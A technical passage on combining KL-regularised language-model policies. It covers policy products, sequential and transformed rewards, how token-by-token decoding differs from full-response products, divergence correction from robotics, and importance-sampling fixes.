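This separation suggests a modular way to combine demands. The target for several demands is the prior multiplied by one factor for each, so one developer can add a factor for brevity without knowing how another plans to sample from the result. Hard constraints combine unambiguously, since b₁b₂ is 1 exactly when a response meets both. Trained policies may not combine as well, because each is an approximate solution to the inference problem for one target, and good approximations to two posteriors need not combine into a good approximation to a third.

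Training methods with the same target policy can approximate it differently. In *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, Fan (2026) shows that a developer can target the tilted policy π* with supervised training on the reference model's own samples, each weighted by exp(r/β). This minimises KL(π* || π), whereas reinforcement learning minimises KL(π || π*). A perfectly flexible model would reach π* either way. In experiments on Qwen3 models, Fan found that methods with equally fine-grained learning signals made nearly identical updates when the samples covered the target well, and diverged when coverage was poor. Fan claims only that the methods share a target, not that practical training algorithms reach it.

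### Several rewards as several pieces of evidence

Suppose a response faces one test for each reward, with O_i = 1 if it passes the i-th. If the tests are independent given the response, the probability of passing all of them is the product of the separate probabilities:

P(y | O₁ = 1, …, Oₙ = 1) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · Π_i exp(r_i/β)

This is the tilted policy for the sum of the rewards. Independence given the response means that, for a fixed text, passing one test does not change the probability of passing another. The tests may still be strongly correlated across different texts. In the three-response example, a random draw from the reference policy passes the first test with probability 0.4, the second with probability 0.5 and both with probability 0.2375, compared with 0.4 · 0.5 = 0.2 if the tests were independent across texts. The ratio of 0.2375 to 0.2 is 1.1875, the normalising total that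 measured the agreement between the two tilts.

Weights and β change the strength of the evidence. Raising a likelihood to the power 2 has the same effect as passing the same test twice independently, and a weight of one half counts each test as half an observation. Lowering β strengthens all the evidence. If a reward is the log-probability of passing a test, training with β = 0.02 gives the posterior after 50 independent passes. A text with a 99% chance of passing once has a 61% chance of passing 50 times, while a text with a 90% chance has about a 0.5% chance, so a preference of 1.1 to 1 becomes more than 100 to 1. Positive weights don't change hard constraints, because likelihoods of 0 and 1 stay the same under any positive power.

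In Bayesian terms, the division in π₁π₂/π_ref removes the extra copy of a shared prior.

### Merging posteriors from separate datasets

Distributed Bayesian inference requires the same correction when several machines or institutions each hold part of the data and send back only their posteriors. Suppose two clinics want to estimate the success rate θ of a treatment, and both start from a prior proportional to θ(1 − θ). The first sees 8 successes in 10 cases and the second sees 3 in 10. Their posteriors are proportional to θ⁹(1 − θ)³ and θ⁴(1 − θ)⁸. Multiplying them and dividing by the prior gives θ¹²(1 − θ)¹⁰, the same posterior as pooling all 20 records. If 100 clinics' posteriors were multiplied without dividing out the extra copies of the prior, the result would include 99 successes and 99 failures that no clinic observed.

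The clinics could avoid the division by each starting from the square root of the prior, so that the product contains it once. For language models, the equivalent is to train each of n policies against π_ref raised to the power 1/n. Each policy would then maximise

E_π[ r_i + (β/n) · log π_ref ] + β · entropy(π)

The product of the n optima is exactly right for the summed reward, but the separate policies would be poor language models. If π_ref makes a sensible response e²⁰ times as likely as a garbled one, the square root of π_ref makes it only e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as likely, and there are far more garbled responses than sensible ones. Training against the full reference and dividing afterwards keeps each policy usable on its own.

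The clinics are estimating one fixed number, and their posteriors narrow as records accumulate. A language model's posterior, by contrast, is the distribution from which it draws each new response. The developer controls the width of this distribution by choosing β, which sets how strongly the rewards count as evidence. Collecting twice as many human comparisons makes the reward model more accurate, but it doesn't double the rewards.

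### Training on one reward after another

Bayesian updating can also take the evidence in turn, using the posterior from the first piece as the prior for the second. For policies, this means training on r₁ with π_ref as the reference, and then on r₂ with π₁ as the new reference and the same β:

π₁ · exp(r₂/β) ∝ π_ref · exp(r₁/β) · exp(r₂/β) = π_ref · exp((r₁ + r₂)/β)

The second stage reaches the optimum for the sum of the two rewards, whichever is applied first. In the three-response example, tilting π₁ by r₂ gives weights of 0.375, 1.5 and 0.5, and tilting π₂ by r₁ gives 0.3, 1.2 and 0.4. Both normalise to 0.158, 0.632 and 0.211, the values for π₁π₂/π_ref. If the stages use different coefficients β₁ and β₂, the final policy is optimal for r₁/β₁ + r₂/β₂, so a smaller coefficient gives its reward more weight.

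The agreement extends beyond the optimum. When π₁ is exact, substituting its formula into the second stage's objective gives

E_π[r₂] − β · KL(π || π₁) = E_π[r₁ + r₂] − β · KL(π || π_ref) − β log Z₁(x)

The last term is the same for every policy, so if the second stage stops early, the resulting policy falls short of the optimum by the same amount under both the second-stage objective and the joint objective.

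In the second stage, the developer has to use π₁ as the KL reference as well as the starting weights. If training starts from π₁ but still measures the KL penalty from π_ref, its exact optimum is π₂, which does not depend on r₁. Any effect of r₁ then remains in the trained model only because training stopped before reaching the optimum.

Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, treats a model's whole development as a sequence of Bayesian updates, "using today's posterior as tomorrow's prior". Pretraining with human feedback supplies the prior for fine-tuning, fine-tuning supplies the prior for prompting, and these in turn supply the prior for reinforcement learning. Korbak suggests viewing alignment as a continual process in this way because developers often learn about people's preferences by testing models that are only partly aligned.

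Sequential training produces a single model that developers can sample from directly, which a product of policies doesn't provide. But each added reward needs another training run, the runs can't take place in parallel, and the result holds for only one set of weights. Changing the weight of the first reward generally means repeating both stages. The argument also assumes that the first stage reached its optimum. If it stopped at some other policy, the second stage in effect optimises the sum of that policy's implicit reward and r₂, and the order of training may then affect the outcome. For example, if the first stage wrongly makes a response a hundred times too rare, the second stage's target includes the same error.

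### Rewards that are not log-probabilities

Most reward models do not output the log-probability of any event. Training on comparisons determines rewards only up to an additive constant for each prompt, so developers can make exp(r/β) less than one by subtracting a large enough constant. But the constant is arbitrary, and P(O = 1) changes with it. Fan therefore calls exp(r/β) a pseudo-likelihood and the tilted policy a Gibbs posterior, a generalised Bayesian update in which a score replaces the likelihood. Policies still combine by the same algebra, but one can no longer describe the result as the distribution of responses that pass certain tests.

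This matters most when developers add rewards hoping to satisfy all of them. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, give an example with two properties, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. For each property, they compare responses with a reference response that is good enough. One response has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each property, while another has a 99% chance on the first and a 45% chance on the second.

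In the Bradley–Terry model, the standard model of human comparisons, the probability of preferring one response to another is σ of the difference between their rewards, where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). A response's reward advantage over the reference response is therefore the log of its odds of beating it. The balanced response has odds of 9 on both properties, and the lopsided one has odds of 99 on one and 9/11 on the other. Both pairs multiply to 81, so the two responses have the same total reward, and training on the sum doesn't favour either. But if the judgements are independent, the balanced response beats the reference response on both properties with probability 0.9 · 0.9 = 0.81, and the lopsided one does so with probability 0.99 · 0.45 ≈ 0.45.

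### From a sum to a logical "and"

Wang and colleagues repair this by starting from the posterior they want, which is the distribution of responses given that they are good. They define a good response as one that people would prefer to the reference response y′. Working backwards through the formula for the tilted policy, the reward to train on must be the log-probability of that event:

u(x, y) = log σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) )

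Subtracting the reward of y′ removes the unknown shift for each prompt. The log-sigmoid then makes exp(u) a probability. Adding the transformed rewards for several properties gives the log-probability that the response is good on all of them, if the judgements are independent given the prompt and response. In the example, the balanced response now gains a factor of about 1.8 relative to the lopsided one.

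The transformation also limits how much a response gains once it is already very likely to beat the reference. Raising that chance from 99% to 99.9% multiplies the response's probability relative to other responses by about 10 under the raw reward, but by about 1.01 under the transformed one. Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model can reliably distinguish two such responses, so a large shift in probability between them would mostly reflect noise.

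The method was tested by training a small PaLM 2 model to be helpful and harmless, with a separate reward model for each property. The baseline was a weighted sum of the raw rewards, using the best weights found. A response counted as a success if a larger reward model, not used in training, scored it above the starting model's median on both properties. The transformed sum gave more successes at every level of KL divergence from the starting model, and its responses had more balanced scores. Its lead at low divergences, where a policy has had little chance to exploit flaws in the reward, suggests that part of the gain comes from requiring both properties at once. However, the larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the smaller ones, so it may share some of their mistakes.

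In a test on helpfulness, neither part of the transformation improved performance by itself. Centring the rewards without the log-sigmoid made no difference, as expected, because adding a constant to all of a prompt's rewards doesn't change the optimal policy. Applying the log-sigmoid without centring made performance worse than the baseline.

The weighted-product rule also holds for transformed rewards. If developers train π₁ and π₂ on the transformed rewards with β = 1, then π₁π₂/π_ref is exactly the distribution of the reference policy's responses given that they are good on both properties. Wang and colleagues see no clear motivation for weighting the transformed rewards, and adjust the reference responses instead. If the reference response sets a lower standard for one property, that standard is easier to meet, so training concentrates on the other property.

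Policies trained on raw rewards can still yield the transformed rewards if there is a specific reference response, such as a polite refusal. The difference between a policy's log-ratios on y and y′, times β, equals r(x, y) − r(x, y′), because the unknown β log Z(x) cancels. This is consistent with the earlier result that only weighted sums avoid the need for the normalising constants, since comparing each response with a second one supplies the missing information. However, the target policy is no longer a product of powers of the individual policies. In the three-response example, with β = 1 and y₁ as the reference response for both rewards, the target policy is about (0.413, 0.440, 0.147), which is much closer to π_ref than the optimum for the raw sum is.

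Independence is an assumption that can't be verified from separate reward models. If a response has a 90% chance of being good on each of two properties, its chance of being good on both could be anything from 80% to 90%. If two reward models measure the same thing, a response that passes 90% of the time should be 1.8 times as favoured as one that passes half the time, but multiplying the two likelihoods makes the factor 3.24. Adding overlapping rewards counts the same evidence twice, and dividing by the prior doesn't correct that.

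### Is the posterior the right target?

Even if the rewards gave a perfect likelihood, developers might not want a posterior. Korbak and colleagues want a model to keep its variety, but they concede that a single best output may be enough for translation or summarisation. They argue that a full distribution is still useful for these tasks, because it shows how uncertain the model is and because the single most probable output is often poor.

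Other alignment researchers see the KL penalty mainly as an aid to optimisation. It keeps the policy exploring and slows its changes so that the reward model can keep up. On this view, a model should usually pick the output that looks best given the information it has, and choosing at random is not optimal in itself. If people want ten different drafts, the reward should depend directly on variety, since staying close to internet text is a strange way to get it. Some also expect that, at present, any method that limits how much the policy changes would work about as well, even without an explicit KL term.

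Defenders of the posterior reply that feedback may never be good enough to support such optimisation. For a demand like "tell the truth", human judges will make mistakes, and a policy that moves far from existing text can find and exploit them. Korbak similarly defends the prior as a safety constraint, because internet text contains much implicit information about human preferences and a model that stays close to it may be easier for people to understand. A separate argument is that if a model meant to predict the world remains a conditional version of its original distribution, feedback only selects among its predictions.

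Much of the disagreement depends on how much one trusts the reward, and whether one wants a decision-maker or a predictor. The case for the posterior seems strongest where the reward is least reliable, and combining several learned rewards tends to add sources of error. The case also depends on training getting close to the posterior. Korbak distinguishes the mathematical result about the optimum from the stronger hypothesis that policies trained in practice are best understood as conditional models.

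Developers who want a distribution of responses need the full product, including the correct power of π_ref. If they want only the best response, they can generate candidates and rank them by the weighted sum of the policies' log-ratios. This score equals the combined implicit reward divided by β and excludes the prior.

### Agents in an uncertain environment

So far the policy has controlled every token of the response. An agent that searches the web or talks to a customer controls only its own actions, and the environment determines the results. The probability of a trajectory (the full record of actions and results) is the product of the probabilities of the agent's actions and the probabilities of the environment's results. Multiplying it by exp(r/β) and normalising reweights both, so the posterior makes favourable results more likely than they really are.

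Suppose an agent with β = 1 can take a safe action that always earns 1, or a risky one that earns 5 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise. The reference policy picks each half the time. Under the posterior over trajectories, the agent takes the risky action about 85% of the time and earns 5 in 94% of those cases. In the real environment, the risky action still earns 5 only 10% of the time. The policy that maximises expected reward minus the KL penalty under these odds takes the risky action only about 38% of the time. An agent that copied the posterior's choices would score about 0.30 on that objective, compared with 0.75 for the untrained reference policy.

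*Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) uses the posterior over trajectories to improve agents built on proprietary models, which developers can sample from but can't train by reinforcement learning. The method runs several copies of the agent in parallel, periodically dropping unpromising trajectories and duplicating promising ones. It beat prompting alone in simulated tasks such as online shopping and scientific experiments, and with enough computation it also beat reinforcement learning on open-weight models.

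Hwang and colleagues treat the environment's transitions as part of the policy, which makes their posterior equal to the optimum of the KL-regularised objective. This posterior gives more weight to lucky trajectories. That is reasonable when a developer can run many simulations and keep the best one, but an agent with one attempt at a real purchase can't discard an unlucky outcome. The problem doesn't arise in a deterministic environment, because the agent's actions fix the whole trajectory.

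For a single decision, the product rule still holds under uncertainty. The optimal policy reweights each action's reference probability by an exponential function of its expected reward, and the expected rewards add. The rule can fail over several decisions, because the value of an early action depends on what the agent will do later, and an agent pursuing both rewards will act differently from one pursuing either alone.

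## Why combining next-token probabilities gives a different distribution

The weighted-product rule applies to the probabilities of whole responses, but a language model generates one token at a time. Since the normalising constant of the full-response product is infeasible to compute, practical systems apply the rule to each next token instead. Write h for a partial response (the prompt and the tokens so far), and π(a|h) for the probability that the next token is a. The token-by-token product is

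π_tok(a|h) = π_ref(a|h)^(1 − Σw_i) · Π_i π_i(a|h)^(w_i) / z(h)

where z(h), the step normaliser, is the sum of the numerator over all possible next tokens. This is easy to compute. A language model produces a score for each token, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating and normalising. Liu and colleagues prove that, for one policy and its reference, the token-by-token product only requires a weighted sum of the two models' logits. Hamidieh and colleagues use the same decoder for several policies. Both papers describe it as an approximation.

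Multiplying the numerators along a response gives exactly the weighted product of whole-response probabilities. But each step also divides by a normaliser, and the product of these normalisers can differ between responses. Combining whole-response probabilities divides by the same constant for every response to a prompt, so the two methods can give different relative odds.

### The soft value of a partial response

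A trained policy's next-token probabilities already take into account what may come later. For the tilted policy π_i, the relevant quantity is the soft value of a partial response:

V_i(h) = β log E_ref[ exp(r_i(x, y)/β) | h ]

The average is over the complete responses y that the reference policy samples when continuing from h. V_i is the reward for a complete response, and β log Z_i(x) before the first token. For a partial response, V_i is at least the average reward of the continuations and at most the highest, and it approaches the highest as β shrinks.

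Adding up the tilted probabilities of all responses that begin with h gives the probability that π_i starts that way:

π_i(h) = π_ref(h) · exp(V_i(h)/β) / Z_i(x)

The same formula holds for ha, the partial response with the token a added. Dividing the second by the first gives the next-token probability:

π_i(a|h) = π_ref(a|h) · exp( (V_i(ha) − V_i(h))/β )

Training therefore makes a token more likely if adding it raises the soft value and less likely if adding it lowers the soft value. These probabilities already sum to one, because exp(V_i(h)/β) is the average of exp(V_i(ha)/β) over next tokens a drawn from the reference policy.

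Conversely, Deleu, Nouri and colleagues (2025) recover the tilted policy from its next-step probabilities in *Relative Trajectory Balance is equivalent to Trust-PCL*. When they multiply these probabilities together, each intermediate soft value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these values cancel and only r_i − β log Z_i(x) remains. Their proof covers any model that builds its output in steps, including image generators that start from noise and gradually remove it.

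### Combining soft values too early

Substituting the next-token formula into the token-by-token product gives

π_tok(a|h) ∝ π_ref(a|h) · exp( Σ_i w_i V_i(ha)/β )

The optimal policy for the combined reward is itself a tilted policy, so it uses the soft value of the combined reward, V_w:

π*(a|h) ∝ π_ref(a|h) · exp( V_w(ha)/β )

V_w(h) = β log E_ref[ Π_i exp(w_i r_i(x, y)/β) | h ]

The correct rule combines the rewards of each continuation and then averages over continuations. The token-by-token product instead averages over continuations separately for each reward and then combines the averages, so it doesn't account for whether the rewards are high on the same continuations.

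When the weights are non-negative and sum to one, the error has a definite direction. By Hölder's inequality, the average of a weighted product is at most the weighted product of the averages, so

Σ_i w_i V_i(h) ≥ V_w(h)

The gap, G(h), is the difference between the two sides. If all the weights are positive, the gap is zero only when the rewards differ by a constant across all continuations of h. It is large when each reward is high for some continuations, but not the same ones. The token-by-token product therefore overvalues partial responses after which the objectives conflict.

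The gap can also be written in terms of the policies, without the rewards:

exp(−G(h)/β) = Σ_c Π_i π_i(c|h)^(w_i)

where c runs over all the ways of completing h. The right-hand side measures how much the policies overlap from that point on. It is 1 when they would continue identically and close to 0 when they favour different continuations. Since every trained policy is exactly optimal for its own implicit reward, this formula holds for imperfectly trained policies too, with implicit rewards in place of the intended ones. Better training does not remove the problem.

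### An example with four responses

Suppose every response has two tokens. The first is A or B, the second is C or D, and the reference policy gives the four combinations equal probability. Let β = 1, and let each reward have a weight of one half.

| | AC | AD | BC | BD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exp(r₁) | 9 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| exp(r₂) | 1 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| exp(½r₁ + ½r₂) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| π₁ | 0.500 | 0.056 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
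| π₂ | 0.056 | 0.500 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| Full-response product | 0.214 | 0.214 | 0.286 | 0.286 |
| Token-by-token product | 0.278 | 0.278 | 0.222 | 0.222 |

For instance, r₁ might reward detail and r₂ brevity. The opening A leads to either a very long answer or a very short one, while B leads to an answer of moderate length in both cases.

The optimal policy for the combined reward starts with A with probability (3 + 3)/14 = 3/7, or about 0.43. Both trained policies start with A with probability 10/18 = 5/9, and their weighted product for the first token also gives 5/9 for A and 4/9 for B. The token-by-token product therefore makes A the more likely first token, when B should be more likely.

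The soft values explain the reversal. After A, the average of the exponentiated reward is 5 for each objective, so V₁(A) = V₂(A) = log 5. After B, both soft values are log 4. But the 5 comes mostly from AC for r₁ and mostly from AD for r₂, so no response after A has a high reward under both objectives. The combined reward therefore has soft value log 3 after A, which is log(5/3) ≈ 0.51 below the soft value for each objective. After B, its soft value is log 4, the same as for each objective.

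In this example, the token-by-token product performs worse than the reference policy, even though π₁ and π₂ each improve their own reward. Its expected combined reward is about 1.226, compared with about 1.242 for the reference policy. On the full objective J, which includes the KL penalty, the product falls short of the optimum by 0.032 and the reference policy by 0.010.

*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu et al., 2026) combines GPT-2's continuations of "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". The token-by-token product gave too much weight to "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan", because generic openings such as "a" are likely under both prompts.

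### How the step normalisers record the error

In the example, the step normaliser for the first token is 5/9 + 4/9 = 1. After A, π₁ gives C and D probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and π₂ gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The square root of 0.9 · 0.1 is 0.3, so each numerator is 0.3 and the step normaliser is 0.6. After B, both policies give C and D equal probability, so the step normaliser is 1.

Dividing by 0.6 after A restores a total probability of one for the second token, but it also hides the fact that the policies disagree there. Multiplying the step normalisers back in recovers the full-response product:

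π*(y|x) = π_tok(y|x) · Π_t z(h_t) / Z

where h_t is the partial response before token t, and Z is the single constant that makes the result sum to one. For AC and AD this gives 5/18 · 0.6 = 1/6 before dividing by Z. For BC and BD it gives 2/9 · 1 = 2/9. The four numbers sum to Z = 7/9, and dividing by it gives 3/14 for each response that begins with A and 4/14 for each that begins with B, as required.

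When the weights are non-negative and sum to one, every step normaliser is at most 1, and it is less than 1 wherever policies with positive weight disagree about the next token. The token-by-token product therefore gives too much weight to responses that pass through many disagreements, and even small disagreements can accumulate. If a response has a step normaliser of 0.99 at each of 500 tokens, the normalisers multiply to about 0.0066, so its odds relative to a response with no disagreement are about 150 times too high.

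### Normalising at every token is not itself the fault

A policy trained on the combined reward also generates one token at a time, from next-token probabilities that sum to one. It can still represent π*, because the chain rule splits any distribution over responses into next-token probabilities. The token-by-token product lacks information about how the objectives will interact later in the response.

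Earlier work on language identified a related problem called label bias. Andor, Alberti and colleagues (2016), in *Globally Normalized Transition-Based Neural Networks*, illustrate it with a system that assigns a grammatical tag to each word. The sentence "a b c" should have the tags A B C, and "a b e" should have A D E. A system that normalises at every word and has to tag b before it sees the next word can't be certain of both answers, because its probabilities for B and D can't sum to more than one and no later score can change them. A system that scores whole tag sequences and normalises once can get both sentences right, since the third word changes the total score of each sequence.

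The proof that normalising once is more expressive depends on the model having a restricted view of the input. Andor and colleagues point out that a model that normalises at every word can represent any distribution over tags if it sees the whole sentence first. In their parsing experiments, a model that normalised once and could not see later words was almost as accurate as their best model, while the version that normalised at each step lost more than 10 percentage points.

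A language model receives the whole prompt before generating a response, so this restriction doesn't apply to it. The closer parallel is that each separate policy depends only on its own reward. In the four-response example, the first-token probabilities of π₁ and π₂ would be the same if AC were the best response for both rewards, so no rule that uses only those probabilities could detect the conflict.

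### When the two products agree

π_tok and π* give the same next-token probabilities at a partial response h if the gap G(ha) is the same for every possible next token a, because normalising the probabilities cancels a common factor. If this holds at every partial response, the two policies also give the same distribution over whole responses.

The gap is zero when only one token remains, because a complete response has no continuations to average over. In the example, the token-by-token product is therefore exact for the choice between C and D, and all of its error comes from the choice between A and B. For the same reason, the two products are identical for tasks with one-token answers, such as multiple-choice questions.

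With longer responses, a large gap does not by itself distort the odds between openings. If the objectives conflicted equally after A and B, the token-by-token product would overestimate both openings by the same factor, and their odds would be correct. Hamidieh and colleagues state a version of this condition, saying that the two products are similar when the step normalisers do not depend on the text generated so far.

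Exact agreement is very unlikely because a real language model gives some probability to ending the response at each step. The gap after the end marker is zero, so exact agreement would require a gap of zero after every other token. For a weighted average of rewards with positive weights, the separate policies would then have to give identical distributions over everything after the first token. Close agreement is much easier, since errors about very unlikely tokens hardly matter. If the gap varies by at most δ among the possible next tokens, Hoeffding's lemma bounds the KL divergence from the correct next-token distribution by δ²/(8β²), and the total divergence for a response of T tokens is at most T times that bound. For the first token in the example, δ ≈ 0.51 and the bound is 0.033, just above the actual divergence of 0.032.

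When two rewards are simply added, so both weights are 1, Hölder's inequality does not apply and the gap can have either sign. The correct soft value exceeds V₁ + V₂ when the two exponentiated rewards tend to be high on the same continuations, so the token-by-token product can also underestimate this value. The gap is zero if the rewards are independent under the reference policy given every partial response. For example, one reward might depend only on a letter's greeting and the other only on its closing line, with the reference policy choosing the two independently.

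Combining next-token probabilities can give a different distribution from the optimal policy for the summed reward, even when the rewards are independent over whole responses. Suppose a response consists of two binary digits, and the reference policy gives all four possibilities equal probability. With β = 1, let exp(r₁) be 4 if the second digit is 1, and let exp(r₂) be 4 if the two digits differ. Each is 1 otherwise. These rewards are independent across all responses, but once the first digit is known, each determines the other. After a first digit of 0, the exponentials are either both 1 or both 4, so their product averages (1 + 16)/2 = 8.5. After a first digit of 1, exactly one of them is 4, so their product is always 4. The optimal policy for the sum starts with 0 with probability 0.68, while the token-by-token product gives 0.5.

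### One reward is enough to break the rule

The token-by-token product is inexact even when there is only one objective and a developer uses it to change β for a single policy, which Liu and colleagues call realignment. Giving the policy an exponent of λ multiplies its reward by λ, but the soft value of λr is generally not λ times V(h), the soft value of r. By Jensen's inequality, λV(h) is at least the correct value when λ is between 0 and 1, and at most the correct value when λ is above 1. The two are equal when every continuation has the same reward.

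The first reward in the four-response example shows the size of the effect. Its exponential is 9 for AC, 1 for AD, and 4 for each response that begins with B.

| λ | Correct probability of A | Token-by-token probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.528 |
| 1 | 0.556 | 0.556 |
| 2 | 0.719 | 0.610 |
| 4 | 0.928 | 0.709 |

At λ = 1, both products equal π₁. As λ increases, the full-response product concentrates on AC, the best single response, and the token-by-token product does so more slowly. The token-by-token product can also move away from AC. For example, if BC and BD each had an exponential of 6, the soft value would be higher after B than after A, since 6 is more than 5. As λ increased, the token-by-token product would then concentrate on B, while the full-response product would still concentrate on AC.

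Raising a model's own probabilities to a power, with no reference policy, has the same problem. Developers often sharpen a model's output by lowering its temperature, which raises each next-token probability to a power α above 1 and renormalises. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) distinguishes this from raising the probabilities of whole responses to the same power. Sharpening whole responses gives each token an extra factor, the sum of the α-th powers of the probabilities of all its continuations. Suppose token A has probability 0.4 and one possible continuation, while token B has probability 0.6 and ten equally likely ones. With α = 2, the extra factor is 1 for A and 10 · 0.1² = 0.1 for B. Sharpening whole responses therefore gives A a probability of 0.82, while lowering the temperature gives it 0.31.

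### The same error in robot control

Robotics researchers met the same problem a few years before developers began to combine language models in this way. In *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018) trained robots to maximise reward plus a bonus for entropy, which measures how random the robot's actions are. Their method has no reference model, but an entropy bonus has the same effect as a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy, so soft values work in much the same way. For each task, a network learns a soft action-value Q(s, a), the reward the robot can expect after taking action a in state s, including future entropy bonuses. The optimal policy is proportional to exp(Q/α), where α is the weight on entropy and corresponds to β.

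To combine two tasks, the researchers average the two action-values and act on the result. In each state, this gives a normalised geometric mean of the two policies' action probabilities, which is the token-by-token product with equal weights. They prove that the average never underestimates the true action-value for the average reward, and that it overestimates by at most an amount C(s, a). For α = 1, this bound satisfies

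C(s, a) = γ · E_s′[ D_½(π₁(·|s′) || π₂(·|s′)) + max_a′ C(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the next state, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. D_½ is the Rényi divergence of order ½, which measures the disagreement between two distributions and is zero only when they are equal. The bound is the total discounted disagreement that an adversary could produce by steering the robot towards states where the policies differ most.

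A second theorem bounds how much the combined policy can lose by acting on the overestimate. Haarnoja and colleagues think this bound is probably quite loose. They still infer from it that policies that keep some randomness should be easier to combine, because two deterministic policies have infinite divergence unless they always choose the same action.

In simulation, one policy learned to push a cylinder to a given horizontal position and another learned to push it to a given vertical position. The combined policies left the cylinder at average distances of 0.11, 0.09 and 0.15 from three targets, compared with 0.11, 0.12 and 0.18 for policies trained on each combined task. The spread between runs was nearly as large as the averages, so these figures show similar performance for both methods. A real robot arm then had to stack Lego blocks behind an obstacle. A policy trained only to stack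 succeeded in three of ten attempts and hit the obstacle every time. One trained to avoid the obstacle never stacked the blocks, but the combined policy succeeded in all ten attempts without a collision.

These tasks suit the method. A policy rewarded only for horizontal position can leave the cylinder at any height, so it overlaps heavily with one rewarded only for vertical position. The experiments don't test what happens when both policies lead to a place where their goals conflict. Haarnoja and colleagues end by asking whether a correction to the combined action-value could reduce its bias.

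### Divergence correction

Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2019), in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, found an exact correction. They call the uncorrected average "compositional optimism", since it assumes that the robot can achieve the best outcome for each task at the same time. For the reward b·r₁ + (1 − b)·r₂, with b between 0 and 1, they prove that the optimal action-value is

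Q*(s, a) = b·Q₁(s, a) + (1 − b)·Q₂(s, a) − C_b(s, a)

where the correction C_b satisfies

C_b(s, a) = −αγ · E_s′[ log ∫ π₁(a′|s′)^b · π₂(a′|s′)^(1−b) · exp(−C_b(s′, a′)/α) da′ ]

The correction C_b appears on both sides of the equation, so the equation defines it as a fixed point. To find it, one starts with C_b = 0 everywhere, computes the right-hand side, substitutes the result for C_b, and repeats until the values stop changing.

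In the first round, the exponential equals 1 and the integral is the overlap between the two policies' actions in the next state. Minus the logarithm of this overlap is (1 − b) times the Rényi divergence of order b, so the first estimate of the correction is the expected disagreement one step ahead. Each further round adds disagreement from one step later, discounted by γ. The correction is therefore a weighted, discounted sum of Rényi divergences. The exponential reduces the contribution of actions that lead to serious conflict later, so the sum mostly measures conflict that a policy pursuing both goals could not avoid. The bound from Haarnoja and colleagues instead takes the maximum over future actions, so it is based on the worst conflict that could arise.

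For a language model, the chosen token determines the next state, and there is no discounting. If we replace the integral with a sum over tokens, and α with β, C_b(h, a) becomes G(ha), the gap after adding the token a. In the four-response example, the correction is −log 0.6 ≈ 0.51 for A and zero for B. Subtracting it multiplies the weight of A by 0.6, which changes the odds of A to B from 5 : 4 to the correct 3 : 4.

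Hunt and colleagues tested the correction on an 8-by-8 grid, where an agent moves diagonally and each task gives rewards in certain squares. They compared it with plain averaging and with generalised policy improvement. That method estimates how well each existing policy would perform on the new task, then favours actions that have a high value under any one of them. It is guaranteed to do at least as well as the existing policies, but it assumes that the agent will follow one of them afterwards. The three pairs of tasks had different structures:

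| Pair of tasks | Plain averaging | Generalised policy improvement | Divergence correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left and right (incompatible) | Fails to commit to a direction | Good | Optimal |
| Left and up (compatible) | Good | Often satisfies only one goal | Optimal |
| "Tricky" | Poor | Poor | Optimal |

In the "tricky" pair, each task has a reward of 1 in its own part of the bottom-left corner, and both tasks have a reward of 0.75 in the same part of the top-right corner. Each task's own policy heads for the bottom left. With equal weights, however, collecting one of the separate rewards is worth only 0.5, so it is better to go to the top right. The two policies agree in most of the grid and diverge only once they reach the bottom-left corner, so their action probabilities at the start don't reflect the later disagreement. The correction adjusts the probabilities of the first moves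 to account for it. The four-response example has the same structure, with A as the bottom-left corner and B as the top-right one.

Hunt and colleagues then trained neural networks to estimate the correction for simulated bodies with continuous movements, including a jointed arm and a four-legged "ant". On tasks with the same tricky structure, the corrected policies mostly reached the shared reward, while plain averaging did not. The theorem guarantees an optimal policy only if the correction is exact, but these results suggest that a learned estimate can be accurate enough.

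### Why the correction is hard to scale

Learning the correction requires no new reward data, because its equation involves only the policies and the states that follow each action. But it requires training another network, and the correction depends on b as well as on the state and action. Hunt and colleagues train a separate estimator for each pair of policies and vary b during training so that each estimator works for any mixture of the two.

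They also try a shortcut that learns the correction only for equal weights and multiplies it by 4b(1 − b) for other mixtures. The shortcut would be exact if the policies were normal distributions with equal variance and the correction did not depend on the action. In the four-response example with b = ¼, it gives a correction of 0.38 after A, close to the true value of 0.37. The shortcut worked nearly as well as the full method on most continuous tasks, but not on the simplest one, in which a single point moves across a plane.

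The theorem extends to any number of policies, with a product of all of them inside the integral, but estimating the correction becomes much harder with more policies. With ten policies, the network must accept any ten weights that sum to one, so it has nine free weights to cover instead of the one it has with two policies. The researchers estimate the integral from sampled actions, and samples that are likely under every policy become rarer as the number of policies grows. They suggest that generalised policy improvement may be more practical for combining many policies, even though it can miss the best compromise.

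The correction for three policies can't be computed from the corrections for each pair of policies. Suppose each of the three splits nearly all its probability equally between two continuations. If these are {c₁, c₂}, {c₂, c₃} and {c₁, c₃}, any two policies share one continuation, but no continuation is shared by all three. If they are {c₁, c₂}, {c₁, c₃} and {c₁, c₄}, any two policies still share one continuation, but all three share c₁. The pairwise overlaps are about one half in both cases. With equal weights, the three-way overlap is close to zero in the first case and about one half in the second, so the right correction is very large in the first case and moderate in the second.

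## Sampling the exact product, and how large the gap is

A decoder can compute the step normalisers z(h_t) as it generates. Multiplying the token-by-token product by these normalisers gives the full-response product, so developers can sample from the token-by-token product and correct the result afterwards, though they must generate several responses to obtain one.

### Weighting complete responses

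The correction is a form of importance sampling, which uses samples from one distribution to estimate averages under another. Each sample counts in proportion to the ratio of its two probabilities. Here that ratio is, up to a constant,

W(y) = Π_t z(h_t)

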